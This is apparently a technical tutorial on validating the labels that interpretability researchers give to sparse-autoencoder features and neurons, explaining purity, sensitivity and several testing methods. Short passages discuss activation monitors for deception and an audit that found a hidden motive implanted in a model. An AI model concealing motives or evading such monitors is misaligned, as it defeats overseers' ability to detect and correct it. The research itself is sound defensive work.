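# How to Validate Natural-Language Labels for Features in Neural Networks

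## What a feature label claims

Interpretability research studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. One common method breaks the network's internal activity into thousands or millions of measurable quantities, called features, and gives each one a label, which is a short description in ordinary language such as "dates" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers then use the labels to interpret the network. For example, when the feature labelled "dates" has a high value at some word, they conclude that the network has registered a date there. A language model usually writes the label from a handful of examples, and the label may be wrong. Validating a label means checking whether it accurately describes its feature.

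Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues the features of open models, gives two labels for feature 475 in layer 7 of the language model GPT-2 small. The feature is from a set of 24,576 that Joseph Bloom extracted from that layer. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled it "dates written in the format 'Month Day'", and GPT-4o mini labelled it "dates, particularly in February". The labels overlap, but they lead to different predictions. If the first is right, the feature should respond about as strongly to "July 4" as to "February 4". If the second is right, it should respond more strongly to "February 4", and it should probably respond to "February 2011" too, which has no day.

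A third candidate is that the feature may respond to the letters "Jan", and to dates only because January is such a common word. Neuronpedia also lists the tokens (words or pieces of words, the units in which a language model reads and writes) that the feature makes more likely to come next. The top ten include "uary", "ice", "vier", "itor" and "itors", which follow "Jan" in January, Janice, Janvier, janitor and janitors. Of the other five, "ember" suggests months again, while "omore" and "oreal" have no obvious connection to either dates or "Jan". The list is only a hint, because the tokens a feature promotes need not match what it responds to.

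To decide between the candidate labels, someone would have to collect texts that fit some of the labels but not others (a July date, a February without a day, a janitor) and look at the feature's value on each. Random text would hardly help, because the feature is active on only 0.005% of tokens. Neuronpedia's sample for it holds 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, and at that rate the feature would be active on roughly 160 of them.

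The choice is easier for another of Bloom's GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, which has the labels "dates mentioned in a document" and "occurrences of the word 'Date' with various numerical identifiers". The tokens it promotes most are forms of the word "Date". It is also computed before GPT-2 has combined any token with its neighbours, so it cannot recognise "March 14" as a date. The feature therefore more likely represents the word than dates in general. For the same reason, it cannot detect numerical identifiers near the word, so that part of the second label describes only the surrounding text.

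### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number, its activation, for every token. Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because most concepts are absent from most texts, so the combinations seldom interfere with each other.

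If that is how networks store concepts, the thing to label is the combination. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that looks for such combinations. It learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations on one token, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the fixed direction for feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that feature's activation, which is never negative. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the feature activations, and the second penalty pushes most of those activations to zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its activation is above zero, or above a threshold the researcher sets.

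Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. This training gives each feature only an index number and a column of activations, so somebody has to work out afterwards what the feature responds to.

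Researchers again disagree about whether a second network is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in an early, much-cited vision model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the neurons of a recent open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and found that most have a single role or one dominant role. With random text as the comparison, a judge model given only a neuron's description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage.

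That is a strong result for neurons, but distinguishing a neuron's activating text from random text is an easy test. Suppose a neuron fires only on poodles and its label is "dogs". Random passages seldom mention dogs of any kind, so a judge using this label would get nearly everything right even though the label is far too broad. If part of the field returns to labelling neurons, researchers can check the labels in the same way, since a neuron's activation is also a single number per token. The word "feature" can therefore cover neurons too.

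### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, a researcher usually runs the model over a large collection of text, records the feature's activation at every token, and keeps the passages where the activation was highest. The researcher then asks a language model, called the explainer, to describe what these passages have in common. In the method behind the Neuronpedia labels, the explainer receives each token paired with its activation. The explainer's answer, a phrase of a few words, is the label, and it is stored in a database next to the feature's index. Finally, the researcher scores the label. In the best-known version, another model predicts the activations from the label alone, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values.

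Bills and colleagues at OpenAI ran this pipeline in 2023 on 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as the explainer. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each label's score came from ten passages, five with top activations and five drawn at random.

Imagine a feature that fires strongly on dates and more weakly on Bible verse numbers, such as the "3:16" in "John 3:16". The passages with the highest activations all contain dates, so the explainer labels the feature "dates". The five top passages used for scoring also contain dates, and the five random ones are unlikely to contain Bible verses. The label gets a high score even though it leaves out verse numbers, because no Bible verse appeared in either step.

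The explainer can also read too much into the sample. "Particularly in February" might describe feature 475, or only the few passages that GPT-4o mini happened to receive. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, advise testing a label on different texts from those used to produce it, which would expose this kind of error.

### Four claims in one label

A person who reads "dates" beside a feature may come away believing any of these:

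1. The feature fires only on dates.
2. The feature fires on all dates.
3. No other feature fits the label "dates" as well as this one does.
4. The model uses this feature when it deals with dates.

Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence.

Two fractions measure how close a feature comes to firing on only the texts its label fits, and on all of them. Purity is how often the label fits a text when the feature fires on it. Sensitivity is how often the feature fires on a text when the label fits it.

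$$\text{purity} = \frac{\text{texts where the feature fires and the label fits}}{\text{texts where the feature fires}}$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{texts where the feature fires and the label fits}}{\text{texts where the label fits}}$$

Suppose that 140 texts in a collection of 1,000 contain a date. The invented feature fires on 100 texts, of which 70 contain a date and 30 contain only Bible verse numbers. Its purity under the label "dates" is 70/100, or 0.70, and its sensitivity is 70/140, or 0.50. Both figures depend on the collection. In a collection of sermons, for example, the feature would fire on many more verse numbers, so its purity would be lower.

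Oikarinen and colleagues have a small example that shows why one fraction is not enough. They imagine six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the pets alone. Four possible labels then come out as follows:

| Label | Purity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect purity because everything that activates the neuron is an animal. Making a label vaguer can always raise its purity, and even "things" would score perfectly. "Dog" and "cat" each have perfect sensitivity because every dog and every cat activates the neuron. Only the correct label does well on both measures. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, a very common check is to show people the inputs with the highest activations and ask whether the label fits them. This check measures only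 purity, so it would accept "animal".

Oikarinen and colleagues call purity "recall" and sensitivity "precision", and so do Huang and colleagues. They treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label predicted. Someone who thinks of the feature as a detector of dates will swap the two terms, because recall is then the share of dates on which the feature fires. Both usages are valid, but a "precision of 0.9" is ambiguous unless the reader knows whether the label is being used to predict firings or the feature to detect the concept.

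Only the top 0.6% of the 300,000 neurons had GPT-4 labels that scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested 300 of these neurons and reported an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. Because of the swap, these are a sensitivity of 0.64 and a purity of 0.50. About half the time that one of these neurons fired in the test, its label did not fit the text. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" but did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Purity might be different on ordinary text, because some of the test sentences came from a language model that was asked for examples of the label.

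Purity and sensitivity concern one feature at a time, so they cannot show that a label is specific to that feature. Huang and colleagues note that a layer usually has several neurons with similar labels. If a dozen features fit "dates" about equally well, the label is accurate for each but doesn't distinguish between them. A researcher who switches off one of them and sees no effect has learned little about how the model handles dates, because the other eleven are still on.

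The claim about use differs in kind from the others, because a feature could track dates perfectly without affecting any later part of the network. Huang and colleagues distinguish between a concept that a network encodes and one that it uses. Only an intervention, which means setting the feature's value by hand and watching the output, can tell them apart. Bricken and colleagues likewise wanted an interpretation to cover both when a feature fires and its downstream effects, and they wanted the two to agree. For each feature they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues set out to show that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active (purity) and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour (use). They did not set out to show sensitivity, and they conceded that they had no rigorous way to evaluate whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

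### Who relies on labels

Which of these claims matters most depends on what the label is used for. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), an Anthropic team investigated why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to easy questions after the user hints at a harmful purpose. On 129 two-choice questions, its accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%. The team traced the drop to "harm detection" features that interact with "refusal" features and draw the model's attention away from the correct answer. This explanation depends on those labels. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%, which is good evidence that the model uses the feature in this setting. The result doesn't show how pure the feature is, since it might also fire on plenty of text unrelated to refusal.

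If a monitor uses a feature labelled "deception" to raise alarms, low sensitivity means missed deceptions and low purity means false alarms, so whoever runs the monitor needs to know both numbers.

Sparse autoencoders are still used for work like this, and a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool". But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to decompose models completely, now favours research that can help safety work within about 18 months. Part of the reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may catch less. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

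A newer tool describes activations without using a fixed dictionary of labels. To build it, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Each description applies to a single moment in a single text, whereas a feature label has to hold across all texts. Anthropic used these descriptions in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a separate test on a model with an implanted hidden motive, in which an auditor found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

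The descriptions also contain made-up details. For example, the tool's description of a passage about a historical dynasty may include a king the passage never mentions. Anyone can catch that error by rereading the passage, but a false statement about what the model was computing is much harder to catch, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by independent methods.

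## Stating the label precisely and choosing texts to test it

Validation starts with rewriting the label as a rule that two judges, working independently, would apply in the same way. The label "dates", for example, obviously covers "March 14, 2021", but one judge might also accept "1998", "next Tuesday" and "Christmas Day" while another rejects all three. The two would then report different purities for the same feature.

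### Turning "dates" into a rule

One possible rule, which settles most of the awkward cases, is that a date combines at least two of the day, the month and the year, and gives at least one of them as a numeral.

| Expression | A date under the rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "March 14", "14/03/2021", "February 2011" | Yes | Two or three parts, with a numeral |
| "1998", "in March", "Tuesday" | No | Fewer than two of the parts |
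| "Christmas Day" | No | Names a day without giving its parts |
| "the fourteenth of March" | No | No numeral |
| "3/14" | Depends on the passage | May be a day or a fraction |
| "John 3:16" | No | Chapter and verse |

Other researchers could draw these boundaries elsewhere, as long as they do so before looking at the feature's activations on the test texts. Someone who decides afterwards can always make the label fit by counting "1998" as a date whenever the feature fires on it. Requiring a numeral is partly a convenience, since a simple text search can then find every candidate. It also narrows the label to "dates written with a numeral", and any published result should use that longer wording. To test the rule, two people can apply it separately to the same fifty or so passages and add a clause to it wherever they disagree.

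The rule must also specify where in a text the feature should fire. "Dates" could mean firing on the date itself, on words near a date, or throughout a passage about anniversaries. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for generating labels, gives a judge model instructions that favour the first reading. The judge must treat the span with the highest activation as the main evidence and consider surrounding text only where it changes what that span means, as with "3/14". A label that only gives the topic of the sentence gets no credit. The judge may accept a list of terms only if they all describe one local property, so "dates, Bible verse numbers" would probably fail.

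Most language models process text from left to right. In "14 March", the model reaches "14" before the month, so there may not yet be enough information for a feature that recognises dates to fire. A fair rule would accept firing on any token of the date or on the token right after it.

It also matters whether the label is about meaning or form. If "dates" is about meaning, the feature should respond to the Russian "14 марта" as well as to "14 March". In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) had a language model sort 5,238 automatically written labels by the kind of claim they make. The model classed 3,494 as claims about content and 1,413 as claims about form, such as spelling, script or particular tokens.

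*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a precise label. It sets three requirements for a reasoning feature. The feature must fire reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore". And it must still fire when the reasoning is reworded. For a date feature, the equivalent test texts would be ordinary passages with and without dates, dateless passages containing words like "born on", and the same date in several formats.

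### The running example

Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 random snippets of text and runs the model on all of them. Every number in this example is invented.

| What the snippet contains | Snippets (invented) | Snippets on which the feature fires (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A date | 200 | 120 |
| A Bible verse number | 50 | 45 |
| Some other numeral | 1,750 | 15 |
| No numeral | 8,000 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 180 |

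In this invented example, 2,000 snippets contain numerals, including all the dates and verse numbers, and no snippet has both a date and a verse number. The feature counts as firing on a snippet if it fires on at least one token. The label "dates" then has a purity of 120/180, or 0.67, and a sensitivity of 120/200, or 0.60. The feature fires more strongly on dates, but it fires on a larger share of the verses.

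In practice, a researcher would have to build this table. The total of 180 is easy to get because running a model over 10,000 snippets takes little compute. To fill in the other cells, a person or a judge model has to read snippets, and which snippets they read determines which errors they can find.

### Random texts, held-out texts and every activation level

Random text shows how often things occur in ordinary use, which no hand-picked collection can do, but most of it is irrelevant. A random sample of 100 of the invented snippets would contain about two dates and would have a 61% chance of containing no verse number.

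Researchers therefore add held-out texts that are known to make the feature fire but that the explainer never saw. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tests each label on such texts and on others where the feature doesn't fire. It is safest to split the collection by document, because a held-out snippet isn't a new test if the explainer saw another snippet from the same press release with the same dateline. If a researcher rewords the label after seeing it fail on the held-out texts, the new label needs fresh ones, because the old ones influenced its wording.

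Held-out passages are of little use if they all come from the top of the activation range. In the invented example, a researcher who reads only the 20 strongest snippets will probably see only dates. A better plan is to rank all 180 firing snippets by highest activation, split the ranking into six bands of 30, and read the same number from each. The lower bands will include the verse numbers and some firings that look like noise.

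The cutoff for "firing" matters more when weak activations are included. Karne counts any value above zero, but the SAEs Karne used already set a feature's output to exactly zero unless it passes a threshold learned in training. At the layer Karne checked, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% were within 10% of it. In an SAE without such a threshold, counting every value above zero could include many trivial activations.

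### Near misses

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automatic labels tend to be too broad. They propose a harder comparison than random text, using sentences that closely resemble those that activate the feature but do not activate it. They found that testing with these sentences exposes biases in existing labelling methods.

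In the invented example, the label "numerals" is too broad because 1,820 of the 9,820 silent snippets contain numerals, as do all 180 firing snippets. A judge using this label will predict that the feature fires on every snippet with a numeral, so it will be right about all the firing snippets and the 8,000 silent snippets without numerals. On an equal mix of firing and silent snippets, with the silent ones chosen at random, the judge scores about 91%. If every silent snippet in the mix contains a numeral, the judge gets all of those wrong and the score falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

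However, sentences chosen because the feature does not fire on them can only show that a label is too broad. The main fault of the label "dates" is that the feature also fires on verse numbers, and sentences chosen this way exclude all 45 snippets where that happens. To find them, the researcher has to pick near misses by the rule alone, without looking at activations first. For dates, these might be sports scores, prices, version numbers, fractions, bare years and verse numbers. Someone still has to think of verse numbers, and reading the lower activation bands is probably the best way to get the idea.

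### Inserting cue words

A feature may also respond to words that often accompany the labelled concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested this for reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features whose activations differed most between text containing written-out reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that activated each feature most strongly into ordinary text (for example, three single tokens or one three-token phrase). This made between 45% and 90% of the features more active, depending on the combination.

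That range includes some small effects. Ma and colleagues counted a feature if inserting the tokens raised its mean activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations, and they kept the strongest result from several ways of inserting them. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the share ran from 23% to 66% across 14 of the combinations. Even 23% is a large share of features that previous methods would have called reasoning features.

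Gemini 3 Pro then tested 248 of the features that had passed the insertion test. It guessed what pattern each feature detected, wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to remove the pattern. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the highest activation seen on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. None of the 248 features met the definition of a reasoning feature, and many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

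A few counterexamples found in ten rounds of this harsh search prove that the label is inexact, but they don't show how often it fails on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features selected by this kind of contrast. A model could still spread its reasoning over many features, or have features that respond partly to a cue and partly to the reasoning.

There is some theory behind the result. Ma and colleagues consider an activation vector made of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next:

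$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The cue lies along one direction, $\mathbf{v}_1$. The varying part $\mathbf{g}$ is random, has an average squared length of 1, and is spread evenly over $m$ other directions. Suppose the SAE has a feature for every direction and pays a penalty $\lambda$ on the total size of its activations. The best code then moves every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets the small ones to exactly zero. The cue survives as $\max(a - \lambda/2,\, 0)$. Each coordinate of the varying part is only about $b/\sqrt{m}$ in size, so most of them vanish, and the expected squared length that remains is at most

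$$b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

For example, let $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $m = 100$. The two parts start with equal squared length, but the cue keeps 56% of its share and the varying part keeps at most 1.4%. Real training is more complicated, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, but the calculation gives a reason to suspect that any feature labelled as an abstract behaviour is a cue detector.

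Whether a feature's response to inserted text counts against its label depends on the rule the label states. The label "dates" describes tokens, so the feature should fire when "March 14" is inserted into a recipe, and a failure to fire would be evidence against the label. A test for false positives should insert words that often accompany dates but aren't dates, such as "born on" or "published", since the feature shouldn't fire on them.

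### Newly written examples

Existing text may contain too few examples of a concept, or only examples that resemble each other. A language model can write more. But if it writes them from the label and the feature fires on few of them, the problem could be with either the label or the feature.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, generated test texts without using a label. They searched 2 million tokens of text for passages that activated a feature and kept 15 short excerpts, ten with the highest activations and five sampled with a preference for higher activations. They gave GPT-4.1-mini only these excerpts, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write ten similar texts. The score is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely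 to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general.

Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. These features came from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Tian and colleagues tested whether the failures were due to poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini. They had people compare new texts with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each text came from. The raters called 79% of the 62 texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that did activate it. The sample is small, but the result makes poor imitation an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. GPT-4.1-mini also often put the key word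 near the start of the text, where little context preceded it, and this may account for three of the eight highly interpretable features that never fired.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. A different mix of rare and common features in the wider SAEs could have caused the decline, but it remained when Tian and colleagues reweighted the features to give every SAE the same mix.

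All of these figures cover only a selected group of features. Tian and colleagues dropped features with fewer than 15 examples in the 2 million tokens, and features that stopped firing on their own examples once the excerpts were shortened. The second filter alone removed 51% of features from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the largest. Features that are rare or need a long context are therefore mostly missing, and their sensitivity is unknown.

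Texts modelled on a feature's examples are most useful alongside texts written from its label. In a hypothetical case, if texts written to fit the label "dates" activated a feature 60% of the time and texts modelled on its examples did so 95% of the time, the feature would be reliable but the label too broad. The feature might fire only on dates in news reports, for example. If both rates were 60%, the feature itself would be inconsistent, and rewording the label would be unlikely to help much.

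### Paraphrases and translations

If a label describes meaning, the feature should still fire when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Translation is a stronger test, but a translated sentence differs from the original in many ways at once. Karne used Serbian to separate some of these differences. Serbian is commonly written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert Cyrillic text to Latin letter by letter without losing information. A feature that tracks meaning should activate similarly on both versions.

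Karne ran Gemma-3-27B on 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. A feature qualified for a sentence if it fired on the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and a language model had classed its label as a claim about content. Karne then measured how often the feature failed to fire on other versions of that sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
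|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the miss rate averaged 30.1% across the two Serbian versions, about four times the rate for an English paraphrase. Misses were 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin script (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). The features still responded partly to meaning, since they stayed inactive about 95% of the time on unrelated sentences at that layer. Karne suspects training data is the cause, because Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages and most Serbian online is probably in Latin script.

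The fourfold gap is an upper limit because a feature had to fire on the English original to qualify, which gave the English paraphrase an advantage. The Russian original had a similar advantage. Neither Serbian version had one, so the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is fairer than the comparison with English.

Karne also looked only at the last token of each sentence. A feature that fires on a date and then stops would qualify only when the sentence ended with a date, so the results provide little evidence about labels for single words or expressions.

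Karne checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences that the feature had missed. In one published example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Serbian version. The label doesn't fit that sentence in any language and doesn't explain why the feature fired in English, so missing the Serbian version is hardly a failure to follow the labelled concept. The miss rates therefore mix features that fail to carry over to Serbian with labels that were wrong from the start. The sample is small and Karne was the only reader, so the proportions are rough.

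Anyone repeating this test also needs to check the paraphrases, because a bad translation could easily be mistaken for a failure of the feature. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Karne's paraphrases, and native speakers judged whether each one kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 90.7% of the Russian and only 70.7% of the Serbian. Most corrections changed just a few words, and Karne found that they did not account for the results.

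For a label like "dates", the instructions to the paraphraser would have to change. Karne told the model to leave numbers unchanged, but to test "dates" the paraphraser should rewrite "14 March 2021" as "2021-03-14" and "March 14th, 2021". Each paraphrase must also still fit the label's rule. The rule requires a numeral, so it would not count against the label if the feature did not activate on "the fourteenth of March".

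### Reweighting to natural frequencies

A researcher who follows this advice will end up with far more verse numbers than ordinary text contains, and raw percentages from such a sample will mislead. The correction is to give each snippet a weight. Divide the collection into groups, called strata, and let $N_s$ be the number of snippets in stratum $s$ and $n_s$ the number that somebody reads. Each snippet read from that stratum then stands for $w = N_s / n_s$ snippets, and

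$$\text{purity} \approx \frac{\text{total weight of snippets where the feature fires and the label fits}}{\text{total weight of snippets where the feature fires}}$$

In the invented example, suppose that searches for month names, books of the Bible and digits sort the 10,000 snippets correctly, and that the researcher reads 600 of them.

| Stratum | Snippets (invented) | Read | Weight | Firings among those read | Weighted firings |
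|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 200 | 100 | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Verse number | 50 | 50 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Other numeral | 1,750 | 350 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| No numeral | 8,000 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Without weights, purity is 60/108, or 0.56, because the sample overrepresents verses relative to dates. With weights, it is 120/180, or 0.67, as in the full collection. Real searches will put some dates in the wrong stratum. These errors don't harm the method as long as a reader judges whether the label fits and the stratum is used only to set the weight.

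When weights are large, a single snippet can change the estimate a lot. If the feature had fired on one of the 100 snippets without numerals, that snippet would have counted as 80 and pulled the estimated purity down to 0.46. The researcher can avoid this problem here by running the model on all 8,000 snippets, which takes little compute, and counting the firings exactly. To measure purity, the researcher then only needs to read the 180 firing snippets, or a sample from each activation band weighted by the size of the band.

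Measuring sensitivity takes more work, since the researcher has to find dates on which the feature does not activate. The invented collection has 80 of them among 9,820 inactive snippets, so a random sample of 100 inactive snippets would contain fewer than one on average. Searching the inactive snippets for numerals leaves 1,820, of which about one in 23 contains a date. This search misses no dates, because the rule requires a date to include a numeral.

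Newly written texts, paraphrases and texts with inserted words have no natural frequency, so they have no correct weight. Their results belong in separate rows beside the weighted estimate, which should exclude them.

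## Checking whether the feature has one meaning

If a feature has two unrelated meanings, any single label will be wrong, so researchers should look for a second meaning before they work on the wording. In the invented example, the feature fires on 180 snippets: 120 with a date, 45 with a Bible verse number and 15 with some other numeral. Changing the label from "dates" to "calendar dates that include a numeral" leaves purity at 0.67, because the verse numbers still don't fit. Widening it to "numerals" raises purity to 1 but lowers sensitivity to 0.09, because the feature fires on only 180 of the 2,000 snippets that contain numerals.

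An undetected second meaning also makes the results of later steps harder to interpret. For example, people may disagree about what to call a feature because the examples they saw contained the two meanings in different proportions.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed that a single neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, could appear to encode one simple concept while encoding something far more complex. Suppose a neuron's top examples are song titles in one text collection and sentences starting with a date in another. A researcher with only the second collection would see a clear pattern and have no reason to suspect a second meaning.

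Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion that a neuron has one meaning to the geometry of BERT's internal space and the narrowness of common text datasets. A neuron's activation is a position along one axis of that space. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the sentences farthest along an axis often share a topic, whether or not the axis represents that topic. Another dataset fills a different part of the space, so a different group of similar sentences lies farthest along the axis.

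The same thing happened with linear combinations of neurons. An SAE feature is also a linear combination, followed by a threshold, so it could produce the same illusion. The illusion should be less severe because sparse training keeps the feature from activating on most text, but the only way to find out is to run it on more than one kind of text. In a collection of sermons that mention no dates, the invented feature's top examples would all be verse numbers, and an explainer would label it "Bible verse numbers" with just as much apparent support.

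### Meanings hidden at lower activations

A second meaning can also stay hidden within one collection if it produces weaker activations. Suppose the six bands of firing snippets, ranked by activation, contain the following.

| Band | Dates (invented) | Verse numbers (invented) | Other numerals (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 2 |
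| 5 | 9 | 17 | 4 |
| 6 (weakest) | 6 | 15 | 9 |

The 90 strongest snippets contain only dates, so giving the explainer more top examples does not help much. Sampling ten snippets from each band instead would include about 15 verse numbers.

An easy remedy in this example is to count the feature as firing only when its activation reaches the level of the top three bands. This raises the purity of the label "dates" to 1 but lowers its sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.45 (90/200). The label has to include the threshold, because the feature still has both meanings below it.

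In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) plotted the activations of single neurons and SAE features on four kinds of news story. Some responded to several kinds, but at clearly different strengths. The researchers argue that such a unit may still count as monosemantic. That is reasonable for someone who uses the exact activation. But if a feature labelled "dates" also fires on verse numbers, someone who sees only that it fired will mistake those verse numbers for dates.

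### The intruder test

Someone who reads the lower bands has to judge whether the examples belong together, and the intruder test turns that judgement into a score. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test for topic models. A topic model summarises a collection of documents as a set of topics, each of which gives high probability to certain words. People saw a topic's five most probable words plus one intruder, in random order, and were asked which word did not belong. Most people can easily spot "apple" in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". Each intruder was improbable in the topic being tested but common in another, so people could not reject it just because it was rare. The score was the share of people who found the intruder.

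One topic from *New York Times* articles had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" among its top words. When asked to find a planted word that didn't belong, seven out of eight people chose "taxis" instead. People should make the same kind of mistake with a feature that has a second meaning. Chang and colleagues also found that the topic models that best predicted unseen documents often had less coherent topics, so measuring predictions could not replace asking people.

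Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted the test to SAE features. It needs no label:

1. Divide the texts that activate the feature into ten equal groups by strength, and pick one group.
2. Draw four 32-token texts from that group and mark the tokens on which the feature fires.
3. Add an intruder, a text that activates other features but not this one, and mark a similar number of its tokens at random.
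4. Show the judge all five texts and ask which is the odd one out.
5. Repeat with new texts from all ten groups. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing would give 20%.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 features of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time overall and 78% of the time among the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

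On the same features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's test scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. The correlations for Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ 32B and Gemini Flash 2.0 were between 0.76 and 0.80, but the correlation for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.52. People mostly scored higher than Claude, which suggests that Claude was not relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores correlated with each judge's at 0.86 and 0.69.

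A good model judge therefore seems able to rank features in place of a person. But the human scores are rough, because people tested each feature only 10 to 20 times. At a true accuracy of 64%, the standard error over 15 tests is about 12 percentage points. Both human judges had also designed the study, and people new to the task might do worse.

A high score shows that the feature's examples share something the intruders lack, but this need not be a single meaning. In the invented example, 8,000 of the 9,820 silent snippets (81%) contain no numeral. A judge can spot such an intruder by its lack of digits, even when the other four texts mix dates and verse numbers. The feature could easily score above 80%, the top category on Paulo and Belrose's scale. The researcher can make the test harder by drawing intruders only from silent snippets that contain numerals. The judge then has to work out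 what dates and verse numbers share that prices and sports scores lack. Accuracy should stay high in the top bands, which contain only dates, and fall in the lower ones.

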